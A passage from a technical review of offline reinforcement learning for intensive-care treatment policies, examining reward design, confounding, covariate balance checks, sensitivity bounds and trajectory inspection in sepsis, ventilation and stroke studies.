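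The reward also includes ventilator-free days, a common outcome in ventilation trials, usually defined as the number of the first 28 or 30 days that a patient spends alive and off the ventilator. Some trials score every death in that period as zero, but Yousuf and colleagues count the days between coming off the ventilator and dying. With a 30-day limit, a patient who comes off on day 5 and dies on day 20 scores 15, while a survivor who needs the ventilator for 20 days scores 10. The researchers chose this rule to distinguish patients who die on the ventilator from those who die after leaving it, but it can give a patient who dies a higher score than one who survives. Anyone can find such cases by calculating the reward for a few invented patients before training.

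### One outcome for many decisions

A reward for survival avoids these problems, but it reveals little about the effect of any single dose. In the sepsis records that Gottesman and colleagues used, a stay could include up to 20 decisions before the single outcome. They contrast this with diabetes, where each decision could be rewarded based on whether the patient's blood glucose stayed in range.

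Suppose choosing one dose over another changes the risk of death by 1 percentage point, in a group where about 20% of patients die. Even a randomised trial would need about 25,000 patients on each dose to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Gottesman and colleagues had fewer than 25,000 patients in total. The estimated value of a whole policy can be more precise because it adds up the effects of many decisions. But a policy with twelve helpful recommendations and one harmful one may still have a good average.

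Early rewards added to a late one can be too small to matter. Yousuf and colleagues trained a ventilation policy with +100 for survival and -100 for death, and found a correlation of -0.04 between its estimated values and how well patients stayed within safe ranges. Adding the hourly points for safe ranges raised the correlation only to 0.04, presumably because one point an hour is small compared with the 200-point difference between survival and death.

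They solved this by replacing survival with ventilator-free days and giving that part of the reward at every hour of the stay. The correlation rose to 0.37. Part of that correlation is circular, since the range points belong to the reward, and the result doesn't show that patients would do better.

Repeating a final score every hour can also favour long stays. A survivor ventilated for one day has 29 ventilator-free days out of 30, and that fraction is added to the reward 24 times. For a survivor ventilated for five days, the fraction is 25 out of 30, and it is added 120 times. Without discounting, the totals are about 23 and 100, each multiplied by the weight the researchers gave this score. The hourly penalty works in the other direction and may have been large enough to offset this, since longer stays had lower values under the trained policy (a correlation of -0.33). But whether the reward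 favours a short or a long stay depends on a weight researchers set by hand.

### Missing and wrongly recorded rewards

Some recording errors are fairly harmless. If a hospital wrongly records 5% of deaths as survivals, whatever the treatment, every difference in mortality between policies shrinks by 5% and the policies keep the same order. That order can change when the errors depend on the treatment. Suppose 20% of patients deteriorate on each of two drugs, but staff check for deterioration in only half the patients on the first drug and in everyone on the second. If a missing check counts as no deterioration, the first drug appears to carry half the risk of the second.

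Much of the data needed to measure a treatment's effect can be missing, as it was in the Korean stroke registry used in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*. The paper bases an early reward on the change in a stroke severity score over the first 24 hours. About 80% of records lacked this information, and their reward was set to zero, presumably the same value given to patients whose score did not change. The analysis also excluded about 4,900 patients whose outcome at three months was unknown. These patients had more severe strokes on arrival, with an average score of 6.8 compared with 4.0 for the patients who remained.

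Theory gives some guarantees when a small part of the data is wrong. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, allow an adversary to change a share ε of patients' records in any way, including the rewards. They assume that rewards and transitions are linear functions of the patient's features and that only $s$ of those features matter. If the records cover the best policy's choices well enough, their method loses at most on the order of

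$$H^3\sqrt{s\,\kappa\,\epsilon}$$

compared with the best policy, once there are enough patients. Here $H$ is the number of decisions, and κ is larger when the records cover the best policy less well. Cutting the share of corrupted records from 4% to 1% halves the bound, but collecting more records with the same share of errors does not reduce it. When the records cover every direction in which the features vary, some earlier methods have a bound that is proportional to ε itself, so the same improvement would cut it to a quarter.

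These results describe how the loss grows, but they don't give a useful guarantee for a sepsis policy. The theory limits the reward at each step to between 0 and 1, so a policy can lose at most 13 points over 13 decisions, and a bound above 13 adds no information. The bound includes the factor $H^3$, which is 2,197 here. Even if $s$, κ and the omitted constants were all 1, the bound would be below 13 only if fewer than about one in 28,000 records were corrupted. A registry missing four fifths of its early rewards is far outside that range.

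### Outcomes that reflect how ill patients were at the start

Kihun Rhee, who wrote *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied drugs that prevent further blood clots after a stroke. The main analysis covered 44,894 patients admitted to 20 Korean hospitals from April 2018 onwards. At two points, during the acute phase and at discharge, the policy chose among six strategies:

| Strategy | Share of patients at discharge |
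|---|---|
| Two antiplatelet drugs | 58.9% |
| Anticoagulant and statin | 16.2% |
| Antiplatelet and statin | 15.1% |
| None of these drugs | 5.6% |
| Anticoagulant alone | 2.5% |
| One antiplatelet drug | 1.7% |

Antiplatelet drugs and anticoagulants reduce clotting in different ways, and statins lower cholesterol. The outcome was the patient's grade on the modified Rankin Scale at three months, which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death. The standard final reward was the negative of that grade divided by 6, with a further 0.3 subtracted for death and 0.1 added for grades 0 and 1.

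Rhee first compared five families of algorithms using the same reward and an earlier, larger set of patients. The families were conservative Q-learning, batch-constrained Q-learning, implicit Q-learning, decision transformers and behaviour cloning. None showed a gain over clinicians, and implicit Q-learning scored below clinicians. Rhee designed 14 rewards, but tested the corrected ones described below with only one version of conservative Q-learning.

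Fitted Q-evaluation with the standard reward estimated that this version had an advantage of +0.0069 over clinicians among patients admitted since 2018 (p = 0.048). When Rhee added a penalty of 0.2 for patients whose stroke score worsened by at least 4 points within 72 hours, the advantage rose to +0.0101 (p = 0.0002). One grade on the Rankin Scale corresponds to 0.167 in reward, so even the larger advantage equals only about 0.06 of a grade.

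The p-values also need some caution, because they come from 15 estimates that share much of their training data and because Rhee tried 14 rewards. A standard adjustment for 14 tests lowers the significance threshold to 0.0036, and only the result with the penalty meets it.

To check the reward, Rhee trained a model to predict the three-month grade from 743 facts about the patient, none of them a treatment given during the stay. These facts explained 70% of the variation in outcomes. The corrected final reward is

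$$r = -\frac{\text{grade}-\hat{f}(x_0)}{6}$$

where $x_0$ stands for those facts and $\hat{f}(x_0)$ is the predicted grade. A patient with a predicted grade of 4 who ends at 3 now gets +0.17, and a patient with a predicted grade of 1 who ends at 2 gets -0.17. Under the uncorrected reward, the first of them would score lower (-0.50 against -0.33) despite doing better than expected. Rhee corrected the early penalty in the same way, by subtracting each patient's predicted risk of deterioration.

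| Final reward | No early penalty | Uncorrected penalty | Corrected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | +0.0069 (p = 0.048) | +0.0101 (p = 0.0002) | not reported |
| Corrected | +0.0033 (p = 0.132) | -0.0065 (95% interval -0.0111 to -0.0019) | +0.0025 (p = 0.291) |

Correcting both parts of the reward left the policy with only a small advantage over clinicians, which was no longer statistically significant. When only the final reward was corrected, the policy looked worse than clinicians. So the same registry and algorithm can produce a policy that appears better than clinicians, worse, or about the same, depending on the reward.

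Rhee used a two-by-two experiment to separate the two corrections. Correcting the final reward lowered the estimate by 0.0036 when there was no early penalty and by 0.0166 when there was an uncorrected one. The average fall was 0.0101 (p = 0.001), and the two falls differed by 0.0130 (p = 0.004). Rhee concludes that the penalty makes the problem with the final reward worse, because initial severity affects both early deterioration and the later outcome. (The paper describes the experiment as crossing the final reward with the uncorrected and corrected penalties, but its reported effects match the table's first two columns.)

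The paper attributes 218.6% of the estimate's fall from +0.0101 to +0.0025 to the final reward. Correcting the final reward lowered the estimate by 0.0167, and correcting the penalty then raised it by 0.0090. The 218.6% is the first change divided by the net fall of 0.0076, so it isn't a share of the fall.

### Why the correction changed the estimates

If the estimates were exact, this correction would not change a given policy's advantage. The predicted grade depends only on facts that the policy cannot affect, so subtracting it changes the total reward by the same amount under the policy as under clinicians. In the earlier formula, $B(\pi)$ and $B(\pi_b)$ are equal and cancel.

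The estimates changed anyway. One possible reason is that a fitted model adjusts for severity imperfectly, so a drug may look better because the patients who received it were less ill to begin with. Outcomes in the registry had a standard deviation of 1.7 grades, and most of that variation was predictable from the start. The apparent gain was at most 0.06 of a grade, so a small error in adjusting for severity could produce it. Subtracting the prognosis reduces how much the model has to adjust for severity, which leaves less room for error. Rhee calls the problem reward-embedded confounding.

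Each reward produced a new policy, so the estimates in the table describe different policies as well as different rewards. The corrected final reward also dropped the extra penalty for death and the bonus for a good recovery, and those changes alone could have altered the result.

An analysis of outcomes after one year helps address that last point, because neither version of its final reward included the penalty or the bonus. Among 35,744 patients, the advantage was +0.0133 (p = 0.001) before the correction and -0.0004 (p = 0.843) after it. The dropped terms are therefore unlikely to explain why the advantage disappeared. The analysis isn't an independent replication, though, because its patients come from the same registry and most were also in the first analysis.

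Rhee also took the advantage directly from the values that the learning algorithms assigned to their own policies. Across about 450 training runs, the resulting estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation. Researchers who relied on these inflated estimates would have seen a far larger gain before they examined the reward.

### Why the E-value missed it

Rhee had also used a standard check for confounding, the E-value. It applies to a risk ratio, $RR$, which compares the risk of an outcome in two groups:

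$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that an unmeasured factor would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away the association between them. For an observed risk ratio of 2, the E-value is about 3.4. A high E-value is reassuring because few hidden factors are that strongly associated with both.

The E-value for the apparent gain of +0.0101 was 18.37. Rhee argues that it did not reveal the problem because E-values concern unmeasured factors. Initial severity was in the records, and it distorted the result through the outcome used as the reward. An E-value cannot show whether a model has adjusted properly for a measured factor.

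The calculation's second weakness is how it converts a difference in value into a risk ratio. Rhee divided the gain by its standard error and took the exponential, so the result mostly measures how precise the estimate is. The main E-value of 18.37 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 9.4, which would be an enormous effect, yet the gain was about 0.06 of a grade. For that figure, Rhee counted the 15 estimates as equivalent to three independent ones. Counting all 15 as independent raises the E-value to 302, although the patients and the confounding are the same. Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard and probably gives figures that are too high.

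### How far to trust the stroke result

The study is a preprint by a single author, who works for a medical AI company, and it covers one registry. Of the 421 patient features, 414 hardly changed between the two decisions, so the study was close to one of a single decision.

The correction may also remove some of the real benefit of treatment. For the thousand invented patients, a model that uses only treatment to predict death estimates that 5% would die under Policy A, which treats nobody, compared with 9.5% under the clinicians. Subtracting the average death rate for each severity group removes this false advantage, because the remainders average zero in both groups. But Policy A then appears equal to the clinicians, although it would cause 40 more deaths. Every severe patient was treated, so the 50% death rate used as their prognosis already includes the benefit of treatment, and the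 correction subtracts that benefit too.

In the stroke registry, treatment did not follow severity so strictly. Rhee estimated that the correction would remove at most 27% of a statin's effect. In a test on simulated outcomes, the correction removed 24% to 26% of the added effects. Undoing a 27% loss would raise the advantage under the corrected final reward from +0.0033 to about +0.0045. These figures assume that statins help all patients equally, and they may not apply to the other drugs.

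The data no longer provide good evidence that the policy is better, but they don't rule out a small benefit. The 95% confidence interval around +0.0025 runs from -0.0024 to +0.0075, which includes both zero and the original +0.0069.

Two analyses without reinforcement learning give partial support. In one, Rhee predicted each patient's outcome with and without a statin, and subtracting the prognosis cut the estimated benefit by 75%, from 0.0355 to 0.0088. But a separate appendix reports an uncorrected benefit of 0.006 of a grade, or 0.001 on this scale, so this check is hard to rely on. The other analysis looked at further strokes caused by clots, the main thing these drugs are meant to prevent, and found no significant reduction in any of three drug comparisons. Some other outcomes did differ, including slightly fewer deaths among patients on two antiplatelet drugs. A disability scale at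 three months may be a poor measure of what these drugs do.

### When the policy lacks the right action

Some behaviour that looks like the result of a bad reward has another cause. For example, the policy of Gottesman and colleagues intubated too often because it could choose no other treatment. A researcher who saw only the excess intubations might add a penalty for intubation to the reward, although the reward did not cause the problem.

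Suppose a patient with low blood pressure has an expected value of 30 with no further treatment, 40 with intubation and 70 with fluid. A policy that cannot give fluid will intubate. A 15-point penalty on intubation lowers its value to 25, so the policy gives no further treatment. The number of intubations looks more normal, but the patient is worse off, and the penalty may stop the policy from intubating patients who need it. If the policy could give fluid, it would do so without any change to the reward. It makes sense to add the missing treatments and retrain, as Gottesman and colleagues did, before changing the reward.

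### Changing the reward in sepsis policies

Lu, Shahn and colleagues, in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, varied one design choice at a time, including the reward, and compared the treatments that the resulting policies recommended. They used 7,956 patients from MIMIC-III and one-hour steps. Their short-term reward came from a model that predicts the probability $f$ of death within 30 days:

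$$r = \ln\frac{f_{\text{before}}}{1-f_{\text{before}}}-\ln\frac{f_{\text{after}}}{1-f_{\text{after}}}$$

If the predicted risk falls from 50% to 20%, the reward is the drop in log-odds, which is ln 4, or about 1.4. Without discounting, the rewards over a stay add up to the difference in log-odds between the first and last predictions, so they account for the patient's initial risk. But the reward is still a proxy, because a treatment can improve the readings that the prediction model uses without improving survival.

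The long-term reward came at the end of the stay and combined the SOFA score at that point with survival over the following year. Policies trained with it recommended high doses of fluid more often. In one version, the policy chose the highest fluid level 40% of the time, compared with 13% under the short-term reward and 10% for clinicians. The long-term policies also varied more when the researchers repeated the training from different random starts.

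The reward may not explain all of this difference, because Lu and colleagues also trained the long-term policies for 15,000 steps instead of 100,000 and used a different criterion to choose among repeated runs.

Unless its printed formula contains a misprint, the long-term reward can also be higher for a patient who dies than for one who survives. A patient who survives the year gets $\ln(1+(24-Y)/C)$, where $Y$ is the final SOFA score and $C$ controls how much that score counts. A patient who dies earlier gets $\ln(1+h)$, where $h$ is the fraction of the year survived. The policy that chose the highest fluid level in 40% of decisions used a $C$ of 100. With that setting, a survivor with a final score of 4 gets 0.18, and a patient who dies after six months gets 0.41.

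The four policies of Tan and colleagues allow a cleaner comparison because only the reward differed. One reward used survival alone, another used SOFA and lactate, and a third used a score based on vital signs. For the fourth, a language model read the discharge summaries and graded each patient's course from 1 to 5. A neural network then learned a reward for every combination of state and dose, so that patients with better grades had higher total rewards. Tan and colleagues take their results as a sign that this reward leads to less intensive treatment than the others, with similar mortality.

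On a sample of 150 summaries, the language model agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.910 compared with 0.917). This agreement supports the model's grades but doesn't show that they measure the effect of the doses. Sicker patients receive more drugs and have worse summaries, which alone could lead the network to give high doses a low reward. In patients with a SOFA score below 5, the learned reward fell as doses rose. Unnecessary drugs may have harmed these patients, or doctors may have given high doses to patients who were sicker than their scores suggest. If the second explanation is right, the reward is confounded, and a policy that treats less will look better because lower doses went to patients who were less sick.

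### Retraining and comparing the actions

Before training, researchers and clinicians should agree on several rewards that they could all defend. For sepsis, these might be survival at 90 days, days alive without organ support, and a version of each with the patient's prognosis subtracted. If some records have no reward, another version should leave them out instead of counting the missing rewards as zero. The researchers then train a policy under each reward, with the same patients, actions and algorithm, and measure how often the policies recommend the same action.

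The comparison has to be made state by state. Lu and colleagues compared how often each policy chose each dose overall, but two policies can both give vasopressors 30% of the time and give them to entirely different patients.

Training also varies by chance, so the researchers need to repeat it from several random starts under each reward. If policies trained with the same reward recommend different treatments in 5% of states, and policies trained with different rewards do so in 30%, the choice of reward makes a real difference. If both figures are about 30%, training is too unstable to show the reward's effect.

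Researchers can compare policies trained on different rewards by evaluating every policy under every reward, since average values under different rewards are not directly comparable. They can check, for example, whether a policy trained to lower the SOFA score also does well on survival. All these estimates depend on the same records, so the same confounding may inflate a policy's estimated value under every reward.

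The results should include the states where changing the reward changes the recommendation, sorted by severity of illness and by the size of the change in dose. Two policies with nearly the same average value may differ mainly for patients in shock, with one recommending a high dose of vasopressor and the other none. Clinicians can then review those patients' records and decide which reward, if either, leads to acceptable treatment for them.

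## Checking for hidden causes, unstable results and implausible cases

The records that clinicians review leave out much of what doctors saw at the bedside, such as mottled skin or new confusion. If something unrecorded affects both the choice of treatment and the patient's outcome, it can bias every estimate of a policy's value in the same direction.

### A cause that nobody recorded

Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records. Half look well to their doctors and half look ill, but nobody writes this down. Doctors give a vasopressor to 100 of the 500 who look well and to 400 of the 500 who look ill. The drug lowers mortality from 10% to 8% in the first group and from 50% to 40% in the second.

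Of the 500 treated patients, 168 die, compared with 90 of the 500 untreated. The patients do not differ in the records, so the estimated probability of treatment is 0.5 for everyone.

| | True mortality | Importance sampling | Fitted model | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 24.0% | 33.6% | 33.6% | 33.6% |
| Treat nobody | 30.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |

The three estimators agree exactly, and all rank the two policies in the wrong order. Agreement between estimators gives some reassurance about errors they don't share, such as unstable weights or a badly fitted model. But all three assume that the recorded state includes every common cause of treatment and outcome. The weights also pass the other checks, with a mean of 1 and an effective sample size of 500. More patients would narrow the confidence intervals without correcting the estimates.

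The same bias also affects the learned policy itself. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) found that learned policies were biased against aggressive treatment because sicker patients receive more of it and die more often. Factors other than severity can also be hidden causes. In the study of ulcerative colitis, Li and colleagues note that patients whose treatment matched the policy may have been better managed in other ways.

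Records can also omit some treatments. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) used 500 stays from MIMIC-III to estimate the value of always giving fluid and of never giving it, and found that allowing for unrecorded treatments may change the estimates.

No statistic can establish that the records include every factor that affects both treatment and outcome, so Gottesman and colleagues want experts to review the states. Even a small hidden cause may mislead, because the recorded doses explain so little of what happens to patients. In *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) trained 81 models on hourly data from 33,779 patients to predict how three severity scores would change over the next 6 to 18 hours. The models predicted about equally well with the real doses, with doses shuffled between patients and with every dose set to zero.

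Clinicians' doses were hard to predict from the patients' states, so the records contained some variation in treatment. Park and colleagues suggest that unobserved differences between patients, or chance, may explain more of the outcomes than the doses do. They also acknowledge that their models may not have used the doses properly.

The result doesn't show that the drugs have no effect. If half the patients receive a treatment that shifts a score by a tenth of a standard deviation, knowing who received it reduces the prediction error by only about 0.1%. An effect of that size could matter to patients, but a modest unmeasured difference between treated and untreated patients could easily mask it or make it appear reversed.

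### Do the reweighted patients look alike?

Researchers who use importance weights can check for *covariate balance*. If the model of clinicians' behaviour is right, weighting should remove the recorded differences between patients who received different treatments. The patients weighted to evaluate a particular policy should also resemble the whole group on admission. In the example of Policy A, which treats nobody, this check would have shown that 10% of all patients were severely ill but none of the weighted ones were.

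In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026) applied the idea to the AI Clinician's version of the sepsis problem, with 25 dose combinations and up to 18 four-hour steps. They kept the patients' readings as continuous values instead of sorting them into 750 states. They had to train a model of clinicians' behaviour because earlier studies with continuous states had none.

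They then compared every pair of treatment sequences up to each step. Each patient's weight was 1 divided by the estimated probability of the whole sequence that the patient received. For sequences $a'$ and $a''$ and a reading $k$, the imbalance is

$$\frac{\left|\hat{\mu}_{a'}(k)-\hat{\mu}_{a''}(k)\right|}{\sqrt{\hat{\sigma}^2_{a'}(k)/n+\hat{\sigma}^2_{a''}(k)/n}}$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ and $\hat{\sigma}^2$ are the mean and variance of the weighted reading and $n$ is the number of patients. Spear and colleagues looked for values below 0.25, a conventional threshold, and also checked whether weighting made the imbalance smaller than it was without weights.

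The full analysis did not meet the threshold, but this is weak evidence of bias because the formula divides by a standard error. In large samples, chance alone would give an average value of about 0.8 even with perfect balance. Spear and colleagues acknowledge that the usual threshold may not apply to their formula.

The comparison with unweighted patients is more informative. The table shows the number of steps at which weighting improved the balance of the typical reading in test patients. Spear and colleagues repeated the analysis with fluid as the only treatment and with stays cut short.

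| Longest stay allowed | 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor | 5 levels of fluid only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 2 | 2 |
| 5 steps | 2 | 5 |
| 8 steps | 3 | 4 |
| 13 steps | 2 | 4 |
| 18 steps | 2 | 4 |

With the full set of treatments and full-length stays, weighting helped for only the first 8 of 72 hours. Removing vasopressors from the set of treatments extended this to 16 hours. Using shorter stays also extended it in some cases, by one step at most.

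Spear and colleagues suggest that either the sepsis studies are biased, because of hidden causes or a poor model of clinicians' behaviour, or the check is too noisy to use on long sequences. Several details favour noise. In the full-length analyses, balance failed once there were more than 625 possible sequences, the number produced by two choices among 25 treatments or four choices among 5. Four choices among 25 treatments produce 390,625 sequences, far more than there are patients. When the researchers cut the training data to the size of the test data, balance also failed as early as it did in the test patients. However, the model of clinicians' behaviour was more accurate for fluid alone, which could explain part of the improvement.

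The earlier studies would still be in doubt even if noise explained the result. Importance sampling multiplies the same kind of probabilities over a patient's stay, so data too sparse for this check are often too sparse for a reliable value estimate.

The usual remedies for extreme weights, capping them or dividing them by their sum, make the check misleading. If clinicians had a 30% chance of choosing each recorded treatment, a patient's weight would exceed 1,000 after six steps. A cap of 1,000 would then give every patient the same weight, as if there were no weights. Dividing by the sum has a similar effect once only one patient remains in each sequence, because that patient's weight becomes 1 whatever it was. Spear and colleagues found that both methods appeared to improve balance throughout the stay, and traced much of this to the weights no longer distinguishing between patients.

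They also describe covariate balance as a test for hidden confounding, but their argument relies on comparing all the variables, including the unrecorded one. In the example of the 1,000 patients with identical records, the recorded variables are balanced even though 80% of the treated patients looked ill and only 20% of the untreated ones did. Passing the check therefore does not rule out a hidden cause.

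### Turning an assumption about hidden causes into a range

Since researchers can't measure a hidden cause, they can assume how strong it might be and calculate the range of values that would be possible. An E-value is the strength a hidden cause would need to explain a result away. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, start instead from an assumed strength, Λ, which limits how far the hidden factor $u$ can change the odds of treatment:

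$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \le \frac{\pi_b(a\mid s,u)\,/\,\left(1-\pi_b(a\mid s,u)\right)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)\,/\,\left(1-\pi_b(a\mid s)\right)} \le \Lambda$$

When Λ is 1, nothing hidden affects the treatment. In the example of the 1,000 patients, the recorded odds of treatment are 1 to 1, but the true odds are 4 to 1 for patients who look ill and 1 to 4 for those who look well, so Λ is 4.

Let $Y$ be the reward at one step plus the discounted value of the next state. The lowest value consistent with Λ is

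$$Q_{\text{low}}(s,a)=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[Y]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[Y\mid Y \text{ in the worst } \tfrac{1}{1+\Lambda}\right], \qquad \alpha=\pi_b+\frac{1-\pi_b}{\Lambda}$$

Both averages cover recorded patients in state $s$ who received action $a$, and $\pi_b$ is the recorded probability of that action. The formula gives extra weight to the patients with the worst outcomes, as if the hidden factor had made such patients less likely to receive this treatment and so left too few of them in the sample.

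For the policy of treating nobody in the example, α is 0.625, and the worst fifth of the untreated patients is 100 people, 90 of whom died. The highest possible mortality is therefore 0.625 × 18% + 0.375 × 90%, or 45%. Using the best fifth instead gives the lowest, about 11%. The same calculation for treating everyone gives a range of 21% to 58.5%. Each range contains the policy's true mortality, which is 30% for treating nobody and 24% for treating everyone, but the ranges overlap, so the records can't show which policy is better. The ranges separate only if Λ is below about 1.9. A researcher who reported that treatment was harmful would need to argue that nothing unrecorded changed the odds of treatment by more than a factor of about 1.9.

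To cover a whole stay, the method repeats this calculation in each round of fitted Q-evaluation, using the lower bound instead of the usual target. It can also learn a policy by choosing the action with the highest lower bound. The method has to estimate the cutoff for the worst outcomes in each state, and Bruns-Smith and Zhou add a correction that makes the result less sensitive to errors in that estimate.

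The bounds hold only under further assumptions, including that the hidden factor is memoryless, meaning that it does not carry over from one step to the next except through the recorded state. A doctor's passing impression might come close to meeting this assumption, but an unrecorded failing heart would not, because it would affect every decision in the stay. Analysts also can't determine the right value of Λ from the data, but they can compare it with the influence of a recorded factor. For example, they can leave lactate out of the model of clinicians' behaviour and see how much the odds of treatment change. If the odds change by up to a factor of 2, setting Λ to 2 assumes a hidden factor about as influential as lactate.

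### Running the analysis again

Hidden causes can produce the same wrong answer every time, but repeating the analysis reveals other faults. For example, when Gottesman and colleagues regrouped the same patients, the recommended treatments agreed 26% of the time, compared with about 4% if they had been chosen at random from the 25 options.

Rerunning the whole process many times shows which recommendations depend on arbitrary choices. Each run should repeat every step that involves chance, including grouping the patients and training the policy. The researchers then apply all the resulting policies to the same test patients. They can't compare the policies by state number, because state 212 in one run may represent an unrelated group of patients in another.

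Suppose that for one patient 12 of 20 runs recommend a vasopressor and 8 recommend none. Two runs chosen at random would agree only 49% of the time. Averaging the 20 recommended doses would hide this disagreement by producing a small dose that no run recommended.

Changing the length of the time steps takes more care. A policy with one-hour steps might recommend 100 ml of fluid four times in a row, which should count as agreeing with 400 ml over four hours. Vasopressors are harder to compare because the AI Clinician uses the highest dose in each four-hour block, so a patient who needed the drug for ten minutes looks the same as one who needed it throughout.

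A policy's advice can also depend on which patients it was trained on. Researchers can test this by resampling patients (keeping each patient's records together), leaving out one hospital at a time, or training only on patients who were in shock. The advice for a given patient will sometimes change for a good reason, such as differences in the kinds of patients hospitals treat. But if it changes whenever the policy is retrained on a different random 80% of patients, the records don't determine what the advice should be.

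Gottesman and colleagues also suggest changing a patient's readings to see whether the advice changes as a clinician would expect. A policy that recommends a different dose when a clinically irrelevant reading changes probably has a fault. But stable advice can still be wrong. In the example of the 1,000 patients with identical records, every rerun would wrongly recommend withholding the drug.

### Following simulated patients

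Clinicians can find faults that don't show up in an average by reviewing what is predicted to happen to individual patients under a policy. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) developed a way to choose those patients and tested it on their own reconstruction of the AI Clinician, built from 20,090 admissions in MIMIC-III.

The researchers looked for two kinds of surprise: treatments much more aggressive than usual care, and unexpectedly good outcomes. To find the aggressive treatments, they listed the 15 states where clinicians had chosen the recommended action at most 1% of the time. To find the unexpectedly good outcomes, they simulated each test patient's stay five times and picked starting states where the simulated patients did much better than the real ones.

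In each simulation, the policy chooses a treatment, the model draws the patient's next state from its estimated transitions, and the process repeats until the stay ends or reaches 20 steps. Ji and colleagues then compared the simulated stays with the patient's real measurements, treatments and clinical notes.

The first patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Clinicians most often gave patients in her state 30 ml of fluid over four hours, about enough to keep a drip line open, and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 ml and a vasopressor. Her doctors were giving her drugs to remove fluid, and an earlier scan had shown signs of fluid in her lungs, so following the recommendation would probably have increased her risk.

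The recommendation depended on six patients who received the aggressive treatment. All six survived, compared with 148 of the 161 who received the usual treatment. But even if the aggressive treatment had the same 92% survival rate as the usual one, all six would survive about 60% of the time. Six records were just enough to pass the original study's cut-off of five.

The second patient had collapsed because of a large lung tumour. He died after he, his family and his doctors decided against further aggressive treatment. In all five simulations, he received limited fluid and vasopressors and was alive at 90 days, and two simulations ended after only four hours. The patient's state did not include the cancer, and the reward depended only on survival, although the aim of his care had become comfort.

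Two cases can't show how common such faults are, so Ji and colleagues checked the whole dataset for the problems they had noticed:

| Fault | What they found |
|---|---|
| Treatments with few records | In the 100 states where clinicians chose the recommended action least often, an average of 6.4 records supported it, compared with 154.5 for usual care |
| Unusual use of vasopressors | Usual care in 99 of those 100 states was to give none, but the policy gave them in 87 |
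| Discharge while on vasopressors | 4.9% of real stays that ended in discharge and survival, but 52.8% of simulated ones |

The model behind the policy also underestimated how long patients would stay in intensive care. The original study cut off the records of long stays after a fixed time and moved each patient directly to survival or death at 90 days. Patients who were still critically ill at the cut-off therefore appeared in the data to leave at that moment, and the model learned that other critically ill patients might leave at any time.

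This fault appeared even when the simulated patients received clinicians' usual treatment. The real lengths of stay clustered around a middle value, while most simulated stays were short and longer ones were steadily rarer. Komorowski and colleagues had reported a close match between the average simulated and real lengths of stay as evidence that their model was sound, but Ji and colleagues point out that averages can match even when the distributions differ.

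The four-hour steps may partly explain the discharges on vasopressors, because a patient who stopped the drug early in the last step still appears to have left while receiving it. Cutting off long stays adds more such cases, but only 10.3% of real survivors whose stays were cut off were on a vasopressor at the end, far below 52.8%.

### What reviewers can miss

The way reviewers choose cases limits what they can find. Ji and colleagues looked for surprisingly aggressive treatments, but several sepsis policies had the opposite fault of withholding treatment from the sickest patients. The search for surprisingly good outcomes might find some of these cases, but a separate search for unusually low doses would find them more reliably.

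Reviewing only disagreements between the policy and clinicians also misses decisions where the policy copies a mistake clinicians often make. Reviewers might notice such mistakes in a random sample of ordinary cases, though they may share the habit that led to them.

Small harms are hard to see in any single case. If a policy raises mortality from 20% to 22%, most patients have the same outcome as before and every recommendation may look reasonable. Reviewers who know how a patient's stay ended may also judge the recommendation by that outcome. They can avoid this by assessing it using only what doctors knew at the time, then reading the rest of the record.

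Clinical notes sometimes include causes that are missing from the policy's data, as they did for the patient with lung cancer, but they can't reveal causes that nobody recorded. A plausible simulated recovery is also weak evidence for the policy, because the simulation uses the same estimated transitions that produced the policy.

### What published studies check

Many published studies do not discuss the assumptions that these checks address. Smit, Krijthe and colleagues (2023), in *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, reviewed 79 studies of treatments that can change during an intensive care stay, 31 of which used reinforcement learning. They looked for three assumptions:

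| Assumption | Meaning | Studies that did not mention or check it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional exchangeability | No common cause of treatment and outcome is missing from the adjustment | 32% |
| Positivity | Every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment | 68% |
| Consistency | A treatment has the same result however it came to be chosen | 89% |

Only seven studies (9%) covered all three, and studies that used reinforcement learning generally omitted them more often than the others. These figures measure what the studies reported, so they don't show how many results are biased.

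The review's findings on evaluation are more worrying. Of the 26 reinforcement learning studies that used real patient data, nine relied only on U-shaped mortality plots, which can make even a random policy look good, and two others reported no evaluation.

Smit and colleagues also examined the effect of adjusting for changes in a patient's condition during the stay. Blood pressure at noon, for example, affects the next dose and the patient's outcome, but it also partly results from the morning's dose. Sixteen studies reported comparable estimates of a treatment's effect with and without this adjustment. The adjustment reversed the direction of the estimate in three studies and moved it noticeably towards or away from no effect in ten others. These adjustments used only recorded facts, and adjusting for an unrecorded one could change an estimate just as much.

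*Position*, whose lead author is Zhiyao Luo, criticises the field for leaving out simple comparisons, such as a random policy or a model trained to copy clinicians. In *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, Luo (2025) re-analyses the sepsis data, using the same reward definitions for every method and reporting results separately for different groups of patients. For insulin dosing, Luo also uses naive policies to help choose an evaluation method, because an estimator that gives random doses a higher value than clinicians' care is unsuitable for judging a learned policy. Nanayakkara and colleagues left off-policy evaluation out of their sepsis study because they did not trust it to separate good policies from bad ones.

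## Limiting a policy to decisions the records support

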